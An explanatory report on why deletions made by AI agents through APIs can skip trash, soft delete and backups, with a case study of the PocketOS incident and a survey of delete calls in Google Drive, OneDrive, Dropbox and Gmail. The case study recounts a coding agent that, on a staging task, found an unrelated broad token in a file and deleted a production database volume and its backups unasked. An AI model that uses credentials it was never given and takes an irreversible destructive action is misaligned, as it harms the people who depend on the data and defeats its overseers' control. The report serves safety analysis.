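# When AI agents delete through APIs: trash, soft delete and backups that may not apply

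## Trash, soft delete, versions and backups, and what users expect of them

Most everyday software deletes data in stages. When a person deletes a file, an email or a database record, it usually disappears from view first, and the data is erased after a delay that may last minutes or months. Until then, somebody can often restore it. AI agents now tidy mailboxes, reorganise folders and run cloud accounts for their users. They often delete through an API instead of the interface a person would use, and deletions made that way may have no delay. Whether anyone can reverse an agent's mistake depends on where the delay comes from, what other copies exist and who can reach them.

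### Agents, APIs and tokens

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by calling tools, running commands or operating other software. A chatbot that only explains how to clear out a folder is not an agent in this sense. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, where it can execute commands, browse the web, read and write files and send messages. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave it to 20 students in an experiment described in *Assistant or Actor?*

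An application programming interface (API) lets programs send instructions to a service. When somebody clicks Delete on a web page, the page usually sends an API request. An agent can send such a request itself, without the page. Commands typed at the command line act directly on a computer or a cloud account, often with no confirmation prompt.

Many agents reach an API through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that uses a shared standard to offer a service's functions to agents as tools. The agent requests a list of tools, picks one and supplies its inputs. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, points out that these tools may come from platform vendors or independent developers, and that no central authority checks whether a tool's name and description fully cover its effects.

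A service must match each request to an account, so a person signs in and a program sends a token, a secret string that lets it act on the account. Tokens, passwords and keys are all called credentials. Each token has a scope, the set of actions it permits, such as reading files but not deleting them. If the token is valid and its scope covers the requested action, the service carries it out. These checks don't show whether a person wanted the deletion or the agent misread its task.

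### One document and the places it might survive

Take a veterinary practice that keeps its appointment book as a spreadsheet in a shared cloud folder. One Friday the file disappears.

The obvious place to look for a deleted item is the trash, or recycle bin, where users can see what they have deleted and restore it. Apple put a wastebasket icon on the desktop of its Lisa computer in 1983 and included one on the Macintosh in 1984, under the name Trash. Microsoft introduced the Recycle Bin with Windows 95.

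Cloud services kept the trash can icon, but their trash works differently. A desktop computer typically moves a deleted file to a special folder and records where it came from. According to Redgate's *Deleting Files in the Cloud*, a cloud service usually just marks the file as deleted and keeps it in case the user has second thoughts. This is called soft delete, which hides an item but keeps its data for a set time, the retention period. Ordinary listings skip marked items, and restoring an item means clearing its mark. Whoever deleted an item can usually restore it without help until somebody empties the trash or the retention period ends. After the retention period, a clean-up job removes the data.

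Emptying the trash does not always delete an item permanently. Some services move it to a hidden store that ordinary users cannot see or can reach only through an obscure recovery screen. Often an administrator has to restore it from there, so the receptionist who is missing the appointment book has to know that the store exists and whom to ask. This store also has a retention period, after which the item is permanently deleted. A purge removes a soft-deleted item, or its old versions, before that period ends. Administrators have good reasons to purge, such as saving space or complying with a legal request to erase somebody's data, but an agent that holds an administrator's token can purge too.

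Saved versions protect against overwriting, which sends nothing to the trash and leaves the file under its old name with the wrong contents. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, gives the example of an agent that organises a directory and silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep. If the service saved earlier versions, anyone who can edit the file can often restore one. Versions are lost when the service reaches its limit on their number or age. In many systems, deleting the file also deletes its versions. Other systems add a deletion marker and keep the older versions until somebody removes them too.

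A backup is a separate copy that a program makes on a schedule. For a disk or a database, it is often a snapshot, a copy of all the data at one moment. The practice manager or the IT contractor restores data from it. A backup lasts until its retention period runs out or somebody deletes it. Deleting whatever contains the backup can also delete it, which is easier to overlook. If the backups of the appointment book are in the same account or on the same disk volume as the book, one instruction may delete both.

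Cloud providers also keep several copies of the same data on different machines so that no data is lost when a disk breaks. Changes to the original, including deletions, eventually reach every copy, so the copies help against hardware faults but hardly at all against a mistaken instruction. *Combining Usability and Privacy Protection in Free-Access Public Cloud Storage Servers* (2016) reported that providers did not publish their replication policies, so users could not know how many copies existed or where. The provider's staff may be able to recover something from an internal copy or from the company's own disaster backups, but the customer can only ask, and asking is useful only until the provider's scheduled clean-up removes the data. For the practice, this is already a hard delete, meaning a deletion that leaves the user no means of restoring the item, even if the provider still holds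 a copy.

### Protection in the app and protection in the service

Two engineers could give the practice's storage the same trash icon and build it in quite different ways.

Suppose the first engineer puts the protection in the app. The storage service underneath accepts a "move" instruction and a "delete" instruction, and "delete" removes the file immediately. When a person clicks Delete, the app sends "move this to the trash folder" instead, so the file can still be recovered. But any other program with a suitable token can send the service's own "delete", which removes the file without putting it in the trash.

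Suppose the second engineer puts the protection in the service. When the service receives a delete request, it marks the file, sets a date for its removal and keeps the data until then, no matter who sent the request or by what route.

By default, only protections built into the service itself, rather than its app, cover an agent's deletions. The hosting company Railway, for example, gave users a period to undo deletions made in its dashboard, but not those made through its API. A trash icon, an Undo link or a help page about restoring files is therefore good evidence of how deletion works in the app, but weak evidence of what happens when an agent deletes the same item.

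Some tools offer the trash as an option. The benchmark *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models ask before acting, includes a proposed action that calls a tool named "remove_file" with a file path and the mode set to "trash". If the agent sets another mode, or omits the mode when the default is permanent deletion, the file skips the trash. The benchmark also tests the wordings "permanently delete" and "remove", each with a disposable cache file and with a thesis. A user who asks an agent to "remove" a thesis has not said which mode to use.

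The developer of an MCP server can also write its delete tool to move files to the trash, as the app does. This protects the files only when the agent uses that tool. If the agent can also run commands and has access to the token, it can call the API directly and bypass that protection. An agent that works through the app's screen, clicking where a person would, gets the same trash as a human user.

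A service that delays deletion may also accept a call that skips or shortens the delay, because customers sometimes need to erase data permanently. An agent can make that call if its token's scope allows it.

### The five recovery conditions

A copy somewhere is necessary for recovery and often not sufficient. For somebody to be able to reverse a deletion, five things must hold:

1. A copy survives the delete call.
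2. The credential that did the deleting cannot also destroy that copy.
3. Someone who is available can reach the copy.
4. Somebody notices the loss before the retention period ends.
5. The copy is complete and recent enough.

The difference between app and service matters most for the first condition. An agent can break the second without any malice, simply by following instructions. Trash and old snapshots take up space, so an agent told to free up space, with a token that allows it, has an ordinary reason to delete a folder, then empty the trash, then delete the snapshots. The third condition can fail for everyday reasons, such as the only administrator being on holiday or the recovery screen requiring a login that nobody at the practice can find.

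The fourth condition is that someone notices the loss before the retention period ends, and that period starts at the deletion. A practice will notice a missing appointment book within the hour, but it may not notice a missing folder of old X-rays for a year, long after a 30-day retention period has ended. There is some evidence that people expect serious failures to be harder to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) showed 73 experienced users of agents short written scenarios in which an agent departed from what its user expected. Participants thought the failures they rated as more severe were also harder to notice, and people who had never met a given failure rated it harder to notice than people who had. Each kind of failure was rated by 14 to 17 people, who gave opinions about scenarios. The study did not measure how long anyone took to spot a missing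 file. The results are still a reason not to rely on a short retention period and a watchful user. The agent may not help much either, since *Lost in Recovery* found that current screen-operating agents lack both the tendency and the ability to recover from errors on their own.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) is the closest published parallel to these five conditions. It sets three requirements for exact restoration after an agent's action. The earlier state must have been recorded in full. The person or program restoring it must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. The second requirement is stricter than the third condition above, which allows for help from an available administrator. The last requirement matters because restoring data does not restore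 everything. If a client rings on Friday evening and the receptionist, finding no booking, gives the slot away, recovering the spreadsheet on Saturday will not free the slot. The paper does not require anyone to notice the loss in time, which is probably a mistake for deletions.

A backup can meet four of the five conditions and fail the fifth because its newest copy is too old. Suppose an agent with instructions to archive finished work deletes a practice's appointment book at closing time on Friday, through an API that removes files at once. A copy survives in a separate backup account, where the agent's token does not work, so the agent cannot destroy it. The receptionist notices the loss on Saturday morning, well within the 30 days that the account keeps its copies, and the practice manager, who has the login, is at work that day. But the backup program runs only once a week, on Sunday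 night. The practice takes about 40 bookings a day, so the restoration succeeds but brings back last Sunday's book, without the roughly 200 appointments entered from Monday to Friday.

Restoring a backup can also erase newer work. Suppose that before anyone finds the backup, the receptionist starts a new spreadsheet under the old name and enters what clients tell her over the phone. If the manager then overwrites that file with the backup, Saturday's work is lost too. Waghmare and Sufi tested this problem on small text files, using four file types, four scenarios and three recovery methods, for 48 trials. Restoring the whole saved file recovered the original contents but erased later, legitimate work in both scenarios where another writer had been active. A merge that compared the saved copy with the current one kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping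 edits for a person to resolve. A restored copy should therefore be saved beside the current file, at least until a person has compared the two.

An undo function in the agent's own software seldom makes up for a missing condition. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that 27 of 435 works offer any kind of rollback. These include reverting a fact in the agent's memory, unwinding a half-finished task and undoing an effect outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion. The last kind is the rarest. Returning an agent to an earlier checkpoint restores the agent's own state but doesn't bring back the deleted appointment book.

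### What users believe deletion does

Researchers have studied beliefs about deletion mostly out of concern for privacy, since people may think their data is gone when it still exists. When agents delete data, the concern is that people will wrongly assume it is still there. Both mistakes involve the same hidden layers, such as soft delete and backups, so the older studies are of some use.

For *If I press delete, it's gone* (2018), Murillo, Kramm and colleagues interviewed 22 people in Germany who regularly deleted things online, and had them draw what happens when they delete an email or a social media post. Four described only what the screen shows. The other 18 described something behind it, usually a "server" or "the cloud", and many of them treated the two as the same thing. Sixteen knew that final deletion takes time. Seven said that an email is permanently deleted only once the user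 deletes it from the trash.

Users knew less about backups. Murillo and colleagues also ran focus groups with seven deletion specialists from a large technology company, who listed backups among six things that users would benefit from knowing about. Only seven of the 22 interviewees mentioned backups in the sense the specialists meant. Three thought that providers keep backups to help users recover data. Others saw backups as part of the provider's business, which users might not be able to access. Later summaries have overstated the study's result. *ExD* (2023), a paper on explaining deletion to users, cites it for the claim that users' understanding stops at the interface, but this was true of only four of the 22 interviewees.

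A year earlier, Ramokapane, Rashid and Such (2017), in *I feel stupid I can’t delete*, interviewed 26 users of cloud storage and walked them through deletion scenarios. They traced users' failures to delete to poor interfaces, a lack of information and an incomplete understanding of how the cloud works. In a follow-up, *What Users Want From Cloud Deletion and the Information They Need*, Ramokapane, Such and Rashid (2022) recalled that some of those participants did not realise that deleting a file from a shared folder removes it for everybody. That error matters more once an agent is involved. One employee's request to clear "my" old files can empty a folder that five colleagues use, and the employee may not have expected it.

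The follow-up study brought together 20 cloud users in four groups. In pilot sessions, the researchers gave participants no list of deletion types, and participants saw only the choice to delete or not delete. Differences between types, such as recoverable and complete deletion, came up only after the researchers supplied the categories. The 2022 paper also reviews earlier studies, which had conflicting findings. In one, most users understood that deleted files stay recoverable for a while, but in another, the younger participants believed deletion was instant and permanent.

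All of these are small interview or workshop studies, so their counts are weak evidence of how common a belief is in the population. Together they suggest that many people know about the trash but few count on any other way to recover what they deleted. The studies also concern people who delete by clicking.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured what people expect when an agent deletes something, including whether the item will be in the trash, how long it will stay there, and who could restore it. Several studies from 2026 come close. In the OpenClaw experiment, Pochampally and colleagues gave students five tasks, and trust fell most sharply for emailing a professor, which the students could not undo. Their wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 on a five-point scale for that task. The researchers attributed this to the email being both irreversible and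 visible to outsiders. None of the five tasks was a deletion, which is often irreversible but visible to no one.

In the Yan study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, including "delete something". That rule covered every deletion, whether or not a user could reverse it. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This protected them less than one might hope, because people had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

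People who work with software say they are warier of deletion. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 69.2% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. One interviewee preferred to do any justified deletions themselves, and relied on backups and on Git, which records the history of a project's files, to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts show whether and how the user can roll back an action. The survey did not test what respondents thought would survive a deletion, so their caution may or may not be based on knowledge of their own backups.

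## The PocketOS deletion: an undo period in the dashboard and none in the API

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent did this with one API call to Railway, which hosted the database. If a person had deleted the same data from Railway's dashboard, PocketOS would have had 48 hours to undo it. The API call took effect immediately, and the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared too. Railway recovered the data about two days later.

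### A staging task that reached production

The fullest account of the deletion is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted on X on Saturday 25 April. Crane wrote that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon" and gave 23 April as the day before it, which puts it on Friday 24 April. Some reports get the day wrong. For example, Leib (2026), in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls Sunday the day after the incident.

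The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before they reach production, the live system customers use. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the disk storage that holds a database's files, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

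The agent needed a token for that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent one request from the command line, calling the volumeDelete operation with a volume's ID. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's ID. Crane calls the answer a confession. The Daily WTF, a website about software mishaps, objects that a language model can't report its own reasoning and only produces plausible text from its context. That is a good reason to ignore the agent's account of its motives, but the detail about the shared ID is consistent with how Railway's API works. A Railway volume can exist in several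 environments, and the agent's request specified a volume but no environment. Railway has not said publicly whether that is how a staging task deleted production data.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients had no account in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

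Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, Leib reports. Cooper told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once the two of them were in touch, so Crane spent nearly all of the two days waiting. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives the length of the outage as 30 hours, but that is how long Crane had been waiting at the time of the post.

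### Why the delay did not apply

Until August 2025, deleting a Railway volume was final for everybody. Railway's *Changelog #0252* (2025) announced that customers would have 48 hours to restore a deleted volume with one click. Railway had done the same for whole projects that March, after many messages from people who had deleted one by accident.

*How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier post by the Railway engineer Abdelwahab, explains the design. The dashboard collects a user's changes into a batch, called a patch, which the user reviews and then commits. Railway's server checks that the user may access the environment. Destructive changes also require the user to be an administrator and to pass two-factor authentication if they have set it up. The server then calls a function that checks for three things: a flag asking for a delay, the user's identity and the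 patch's identity. If all three are present, the function schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators, and the deletion can be cancelled until then. If any of them is missing, it deletes the volume immediately.

So the delay ran on Railway's servers, but it covered only requests that came with the right information, and the dashboard's workflow supplied that information. The published code does not include volumeDelete itself. Cooper called it a "legacy endpoint" without the delay logic, and a Railway employee said much the same on the company's forum in reply to sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*

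Railway's dashboard runs on the same API that outside programs use, according to Railway's *Public API*, so contrasting the dashboard with the API is a slight simplification. The two deletion routes differed in the operation they called, and the one in Railway's guide for programmers, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, had no delay. Before the incident, the guide did warn that the call would permanently delete the volume and all its data.

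Railway's staff already knew that API deletions had no undo period. On 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer with two volumes attached to one database tried to remove the spare with volumeDelete and deleted the wrong one. In *Postgres volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked for any copy, even one from Railway's own infrastructure. An employee replied that the call deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. As far as the thread shows, a person made the mistake, not an agent.

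Railway published its first full account of the PocketOS case on 28 April, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had account-wide access, the broadest kind Railway issues, so it worked on everything PocketOS had there. Railway also issued narrower tokens, for a single workspace or project. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the job required.

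According to the same post, PocketOS had relied on Railway's volume backups, which are snapshots that share most of their data with the volume they copy. The agent's call set off a cascading delete, which also deletes records that depend on the deleted item, and this made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. The wording suggests that some of the backup data may still have existed. Railway also keeps what it calls disaster backups at another site, for events such as hardware failures, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper has said which of these copies PocketOS's data was restored from.

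### What PocketOS could restore and what only Railway could

The answers to the five recovery conditions are quite different for the copies PocketOS controlled and the ones Railway held.

| Recovery condition | Copies PocketOS could restore | Copies only Railway could reach |
|---|---|---|
| A copy survives the delete call | Only a three-month-old backup | Yes |
| The credential that did the deleting cannot also destroy that copy | Not true of the volume backups, which vanished in the same call; the older backup survived | Apparently true of the off-site backups |
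| Someone who is available can reach the copy | Yes | Railway's staff, after about two days |
| Somebody notices the loss before the retention period ends | Yes, within ten minutes | Yes |
| The copy is complete and recent enough | No, three months of data were missing | Apparently yes |

PocketOS noticed the loss almost immediately, but this did not help it restore more data by itself. The token used for the deletion could also remove the company's recent backups, and the surviving backup was too old. The Daily WTF infers from the old backup that PocketOS once made copies outside Railway's volumes and then stopped. This is plausible, but Crane does not say where that backup was.

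Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all of its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". None of these accounts explains how PocketOS combined the recovered database with the bookings it had rebuilt by hand over the weekend.

Other customers may not get their data back the same way. Railway's employee offered antjanlaban no recovery, although Abdelwahab later said that disaster backups exist for every customer. In August 2026, santiago-restrepo (2026) reported in *Postgres and Redis volumes deleted from an active project* that both of a project's volumes were gone when the customer returned to it after about six months. Railway's automated support replied that the volumes had been removed while the subscription was inactive and that no "customer-facing recovery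 path" existed. That case is weaker evidence, because the loss was older and the customer's plan included no backups. Still, Crane was the only one of these three customers to get the data back, and the only one whose complaint had gone viral. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the following Thursday, and the attention probably made a difference.

### Who was at fault

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, but blames Railway more because its design affected all its customers. Crane's post makes five demands. Destructive operations should need a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. Tokens should be limited by operation, environment and resource. Backups should not be lost when the volume they protect is lost. Providers should publish how quickly they will recover data. APIs and token systems should enforce the rules that stop an agent, because an agent can ignore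 instructions in its prompt.

The first demand has drawn the most argument. Crane complains that the API neither required anyone to type "DELETE" nor warned that the volume held production data. The Daily WTF replies that most cloud providers' APIs don't do this either, because providers presume that a request with valid credentials is intentional. Abdelwahab describes the same convention from Railway's side, saying that an operation runs once an authenticated program calls it. Companies build automated release scripts that rely on this convention. If a script deletes test volumes at night, nobody is there to answer a confirmation prompt.

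A confirmation step inside the API would probably not have stopped this agent either. A program that can search a disk for a token can also send a second request, or supply the volume's name if the API requires it. Crane suggested requiring the name, but that fails Crane's own test. Approval by text message or email would work better, as long as the agent can't read the messages, but it would halt every unattended script that deletes anything. A delay avoids this problem because the script gets its answer immediately and a person can still cancel the deletion later. The critics therefore have the better argument about confirmation, but that doesn't excuse Railway for building a delay and leaving it out of the API.

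Crane and Abdelwahab are each partly right about tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", or all-powerful, and Abdelwahab replied that the right scope existed. A Railway token could be limited to one environment but not to particular actions. The Daily WTF's writer created a project token, the narrowest kind, and found no way to restrict what it could do within its environment. A project token for staging would have protected the production database. But PocketOS wanted to manage domains, and a token that could do that in production could also delete production volumes.

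Critics also fault PocketOS for leaving such a token where an agent could find it. "Didn't give it access, it found it," Crane replied, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The distinction makes little practical difference, because an agent running on a developer's machine can usually read the files the developer can read, including any that contain tokens. Crane mentions only a file, and Abdelwahab places it on the user's own machine, so The Daily WTF goes too far in accusing PocketOS of keeping the token in source control, the shared record of a project's code.

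Blame for the lost backups is harder to divide evenly. Railway stated in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, though Crane calls the sentence "buried". The Daily WTF criticises Railway for the design and PocketOS for not reading about a feature it depended on. "Backup" is a misleading name for a copy that is deleted with the original. But PocketOS held other companies' bookings and had no independent copy less than three months old, so a closed account or a failure at Railway could have hurt it just as badly without an agent.

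Cursor's share of the responsibility is the least clear. Crane quotes its documentation as advertising guardrails that can stop commands from altering production. The Daily WTF suspects that PocketOS had switched off the approval prompts, but Crane does not describe the settings. The instruction the agent quoted back to Crane forbade destructive Git commands, which do not include calls to a hosting company's API. The written rules did not prevent the deletion, which supports Crane's last demand. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

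### What Railway changed

Within days, Railway gave volumeDelete the same 48-hour delay. Abdelwahab announced the change on 28 April, and Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) confirmed it on 1 May, acknowledging that the call had previously left "no recovery path". Abdelwahab said Railway now delays deletion of the backups as well, and promised to look again at how customers create tokens.

A customer complaint shows the main change in effect. In August 2026, meirelon complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that volumeDelete kept reporting success while the volume remained. Railway's automated support explained that the volume was in its 48-hour window and that a restoration link had been emailed. The customer had repeated the deletion several times, by API and by command line, so repeating the call does not seem to shorten the delay. An agent could misread the success message in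 the same way, since it omits any mention of the delay.

Restoring a volume within the 48 hours still depends on somebody finding that email. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes an anonymous customer's attempt in July to rescue a deleted development database by attaching the volume to another service. The commands appeared to work, but the customer could not reach the data and lost it. Support replied that a deleted volume is frozen, and that the way to get it back is the link sent to the workspace's administrators. As meirelon found, a volume with no service attached does not appear in the dashboard, so the email may be the only visible sign that such a volume can be rescued.

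The delay can also cause problems. *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, written by a customer, describes being unable to reinstall a service in May because the deleted volume still counted towards a storage limit.

Some press coverage credits Railway with a safeguard that has little to do with this case. After the incident, Cooper promoted a product called Guardrails, and ABC News described new guardrails that Cursor now uses. Guardrails is a Railway product, which the company had announced in *Changelog #0284* (2026) on 3 April, three weeks before the deletion. According to Abdelwahab, its two policies at the time restricted public web domains and network connections, so neither concerned deletion.

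Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which gives agents a fixed set of tools and uses short-lived tokens. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue" is too strong, because an agent can still call the API directly with a token it finds elsewhere.

In August 2026, Railway's guide to managing volumes still described volumeDelete as permanent and did not mention the 48-hour undo period. This error is on the safe side, since it leads users to expect less protection than they have. In early December, Railway's page on tokens still listed account, workspace and project tokens, none of them limited to particular actions, so a token made for managing domains can still start a deletion.

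In December, Railway's *Backups* still warned that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. No customer appears to have reported testing whether cancelling a deletion restores them. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for users of the Postgres database, gives a blunter warning than anything the company published before April. It says that if a customer deletes a volume or a whole project, only database exports stored off-site will survive, and that customers must set those up themselves.

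## Cloud files and email: what each delete call does

The API call that deleted PocketOS's database lacked the delay that Railway's dashboard offered. Google, Microsoft and Dropbox let programs choose between recoverable and permanent deletion by providing a separate API call for each. But a call's name doesn't reliably indicate whether the deletion is permanent. A call named "delete" permanently deletes a file in Google Drive, moves a file to the recycle bin in OneDrive, and appears to move an Outlook message to a recovery folder that its owner may never have opened.

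### "Delete" in Google Drive and in OneDrive

Google's guide for Drive programmers describes two ways to remove a file. To move a file to the trash, a program calls files.update, the general call for changing a file's details, and sets the "trashed" field to true. The file stays in the trash for 30 days, and setting the field back to false restores it. Calling files.delete skips the trash and removes the file permanently. An agent that tries to trash a file by picking the call with the most obvious name will therefore delete it permanently.

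OneDrive works the other way round, as does SharePoint, where organisations keep shared files. Programs access both through Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's online services. According to Microsoft, Graph's ordinary delete call moves a file or folder to the recycle bin. A separate call, permanentDelete, bypasses the bin, and Microsoft warns that nobody can restore the item afterwards. Both calls accept the same permission scope, Files.ReadWrite, so a token that lets an agent move a folder to the bin also lets it delete the folder permanently. Both also return the same empty success response, so the agent can't tell from it whether a copy remains.

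Blocking one type of web request does not reliably prevent permanent deletion either. Each request to a web API has a method, such as GET for reading or DELETE for deleting. Drive's permanent deletion uses DELETE, so a filter that blocked an agent's DELETE requests would stop it. In OneDrive, the same filter would block the recoverable deletion, which uses DELETE, but allow permanentDelete, which uses POST, a method programs also use to create things.

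Deleting a folder can also delete files that the agent's request didn't name. Suppose the veterinary practice's receptionist owns a Drive folder of old invoices, and one of the vets has added files to it. If an agent uses the receptionist's token to call files.delete on the folder, Google also deletes everything inside that the receptionist owns. The vet's files survive, but according to Google's note on a retired setting, they move to the top level of the vet's Drive, where the vet may not think to look.

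The trash protects a file's owner better than it protects colleagues. In a personal Drive, only the owner can move a file to the trash or see what is in there. If an agent working for the receptionist trashes a shared price list, the vets can no longer see it and have to ask the receptionist to restore it. Files in a shared drive belong to the drive instead of a person, and only somebody with the organizer role on the parent folder can delete them permanently. Google fills in the fields for who trashed a file and when only if the file is in a shared drive. Anyone investigating an agent's work in a personal Drive can see that a file is in the trash and whether it was trashed along with its folder, but can't use those fields to find out when the 30 days began.

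Drive's files.emptyTrash call takes no list of files. It permanently deletes everything in the user's trash, or in the trash of one shared drive, including files that a person put there last week and still meant to check. Google requires the full "drive" scope for it. An agent might make this call when an account reaches Drive's limit on the number of items, because Google tells programmers that moving files to the trash is not enough to free up space at that point. Google also warns that changes to many files at once can take time to show, so an agent that checks too soon might conclude that its deletion failed and try a more drastic one.

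In OneDrive, the delete and restore calls available also depend on the type of account. Microsoft's documentation still lists permanentDelete for personal accounts as well as work and school ones. But when Pernot (2024) reported trouble with the call in *OneDrive Permanently Delete Item*, a Microsoft employee replied that the documentation was wrong and that permanentDelete works only in OneDrive for Business and SharePoint. Microsoft offers Graph's call for restoring a file from the recycle bin only for OneDrive Personal, so an agent in a work account can delete a file permanently but can't use that call to undo even an ordinary deletion. A person has to open the recycle bin in a browser instead. Files normally stay there for 93 days in work and school accounts and 30 days in personal ones.

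A permanentDelete call occasionally sends a file to the recycle bin anyway. Belizón (2025), in *Graph API permanentDelete sends files to the SharePoint recycle bin*, described a document system that had made around 300,000 permanentDelete requests, about 20 of which put the file in a recycle bin. A Microsoft employee could not reproduce this, and Belizón replied that a test with a single request never would. At roughly one file in 15,000, this can't be relied on for recovery, but checking the bin after a permanent deletion takes little effort.

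### OneNote pages

Even within Microsoft Graph, a delete call does not always send an item to the recycle bin. In the desktop version of OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, a person can recover a deleted page from the notebook's own recycle bin for up to 60 days, according to Microsoft's *Recover deleted notes*. In the web version, the page goes to a section named Deleted Notes. Microsoft's *Delete a page in OneNote for the web* warns that a deletion there "cannot be undone", but this seems to mean only that the undo shortcut doesn't work, since the same article says users can restore the notes later.

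The API offers neither. When Microsoft (2015) introduced the call for deleting pages, its OneNote team warned that pages deleted this way could not be recovered. Sharma (2022), in *MS Graph*, complained that pages deleted through Graph never reached the deleted notes and asked Microsoft to make the API work like the app. Another user reproduced the problem. A Microsoft employee replied that, as they understood it, a Graph deletion removes the data completely, and suggested opening a support ticket.

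No announcement or published test since then appears to show a change. As of December 2026, the newest direct evidence is more than four years old, but it is safest to assume that pages deleted through the API still don't go to OneNote's deleted notes. OneNote users can check their own accounts by creating a page, deleting it through the API and looking for it there.

The call needs only the Notes.ReadWrite scope, which an agent would also need to edit a page. A programmer could easily miss the danger, because Microsoft's *Remove-MgUserOnenotePage*, the reference for a command that makes the same request, describes it as "Delete navigation property pages for users".

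In *Recover deleted Class Notebook files from the OneDrive Recycle bin*, Microsoft tells teachers who have lost class notebook pages to check OneDrive's recycle bin, then its second-stage recycle bin. Nobody in Sharma's thread mentioned checking either bin, so it is unclear whether pages deleted through the API go there.

### Dropbox

Dropbox separates ordinary and permanent deletion more clearly than Google Drive or OneDrive. Its ordinary call, delete_v2, removes a file, or a folder with all its contents, and needs the files.content.write scope. Permanent deletion uses a different call, permanently_delete, which has its own scope, files.permanent_delete, so an agent without that scope can't make the call.

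Most Dropbox accounts can't grant the permanent delete scope. In *Delete file from Deleted Files folder(dropbox Recycle bin)*, a Dropbox employee said that only apps linked to a business team can have it and that personal accounts have no equivalent. In *You must be a team administrator to perform this operation*, the same employee told a developer that a team administrator must authorise it. The developer had asked for the permanent scope but needed only the ordinary one, files.content.write. This is an easy mistake because the ordinary scope's name doesn't contain the word "delete".

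A file deleted on the Dropbox website goes to a Deleted Files folder, according to UNC Charlotte's *How do I permanently delete files in Dropbox?* Dropbox keeps deleted files for at least 30 days, and longer on most business plans. An agent can restore a file by itself, because the call that restores an earlier revision needs only the scope that the agent used to delete it. That helps with honest mistakes if the agent, or somebody reading its log, still knows which files it deleted.

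Dropbox also lets a program state which revision of a file it expects to delete. If a colleague has saved a new version since the agent last looked, the deletion fails. Dropbox's check does not cover folders, where a mistake would usually do more damage, and it runs only when the agent requests it. Microsoft offers a similar check on OneDrive's ordinary delete call but doesn't list one for permanentDelete.

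If the file is not yet in Deleted Files, permanently_delete first does a normal deletion and then erases the file. Dropbox warns that the erasure can fail after the normal deletion has worked, so an error doesn't prove that the file is still in its folder. If only the erasure failed, the user can still restore the file.

### Gmail

Gmail's calls follow the same pattern as Drive's. Google says that messages.delete "immediately and permanently deletes the specified message", and batchDelete does the same to a list of messages. Google tells programmers to prefer messages.trash to messages.delete. According to Google's *Gmail messages are missing*, a message stays in the trash for 30 days unless the user empties the trash sooner. A discarded draft can't be recovered, even by a person using Gmail.

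Gmail's scopes guard against permanent deletion better than Drive's do. The two calls that delete permanently need Gmail's broadest scope, which gives full control of the mailbox. Moving a message to the trash works with a narrower scope, gmail.modify, which also lets a program read, label and send mail. An agent with a gmail.modify token can therefore do nearly everything people ask of a mail assistant. It can still do serious harm, but it can't skip the trash.

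Some tools offer fewer ways to delete. Anthropic's Gmail connector for Claude, for example, lists tools for trashing messages and threads but none for deleting them permanently.

Google's statement that nobody can undo messages.delete applies to the user. If an employer or school runs the account through Google Workspace, an administrator can usually restore mail and Drive files for 25 days after permanent deletion. Personal accounts have no administrator who can do this.

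### Outlook and Exchange

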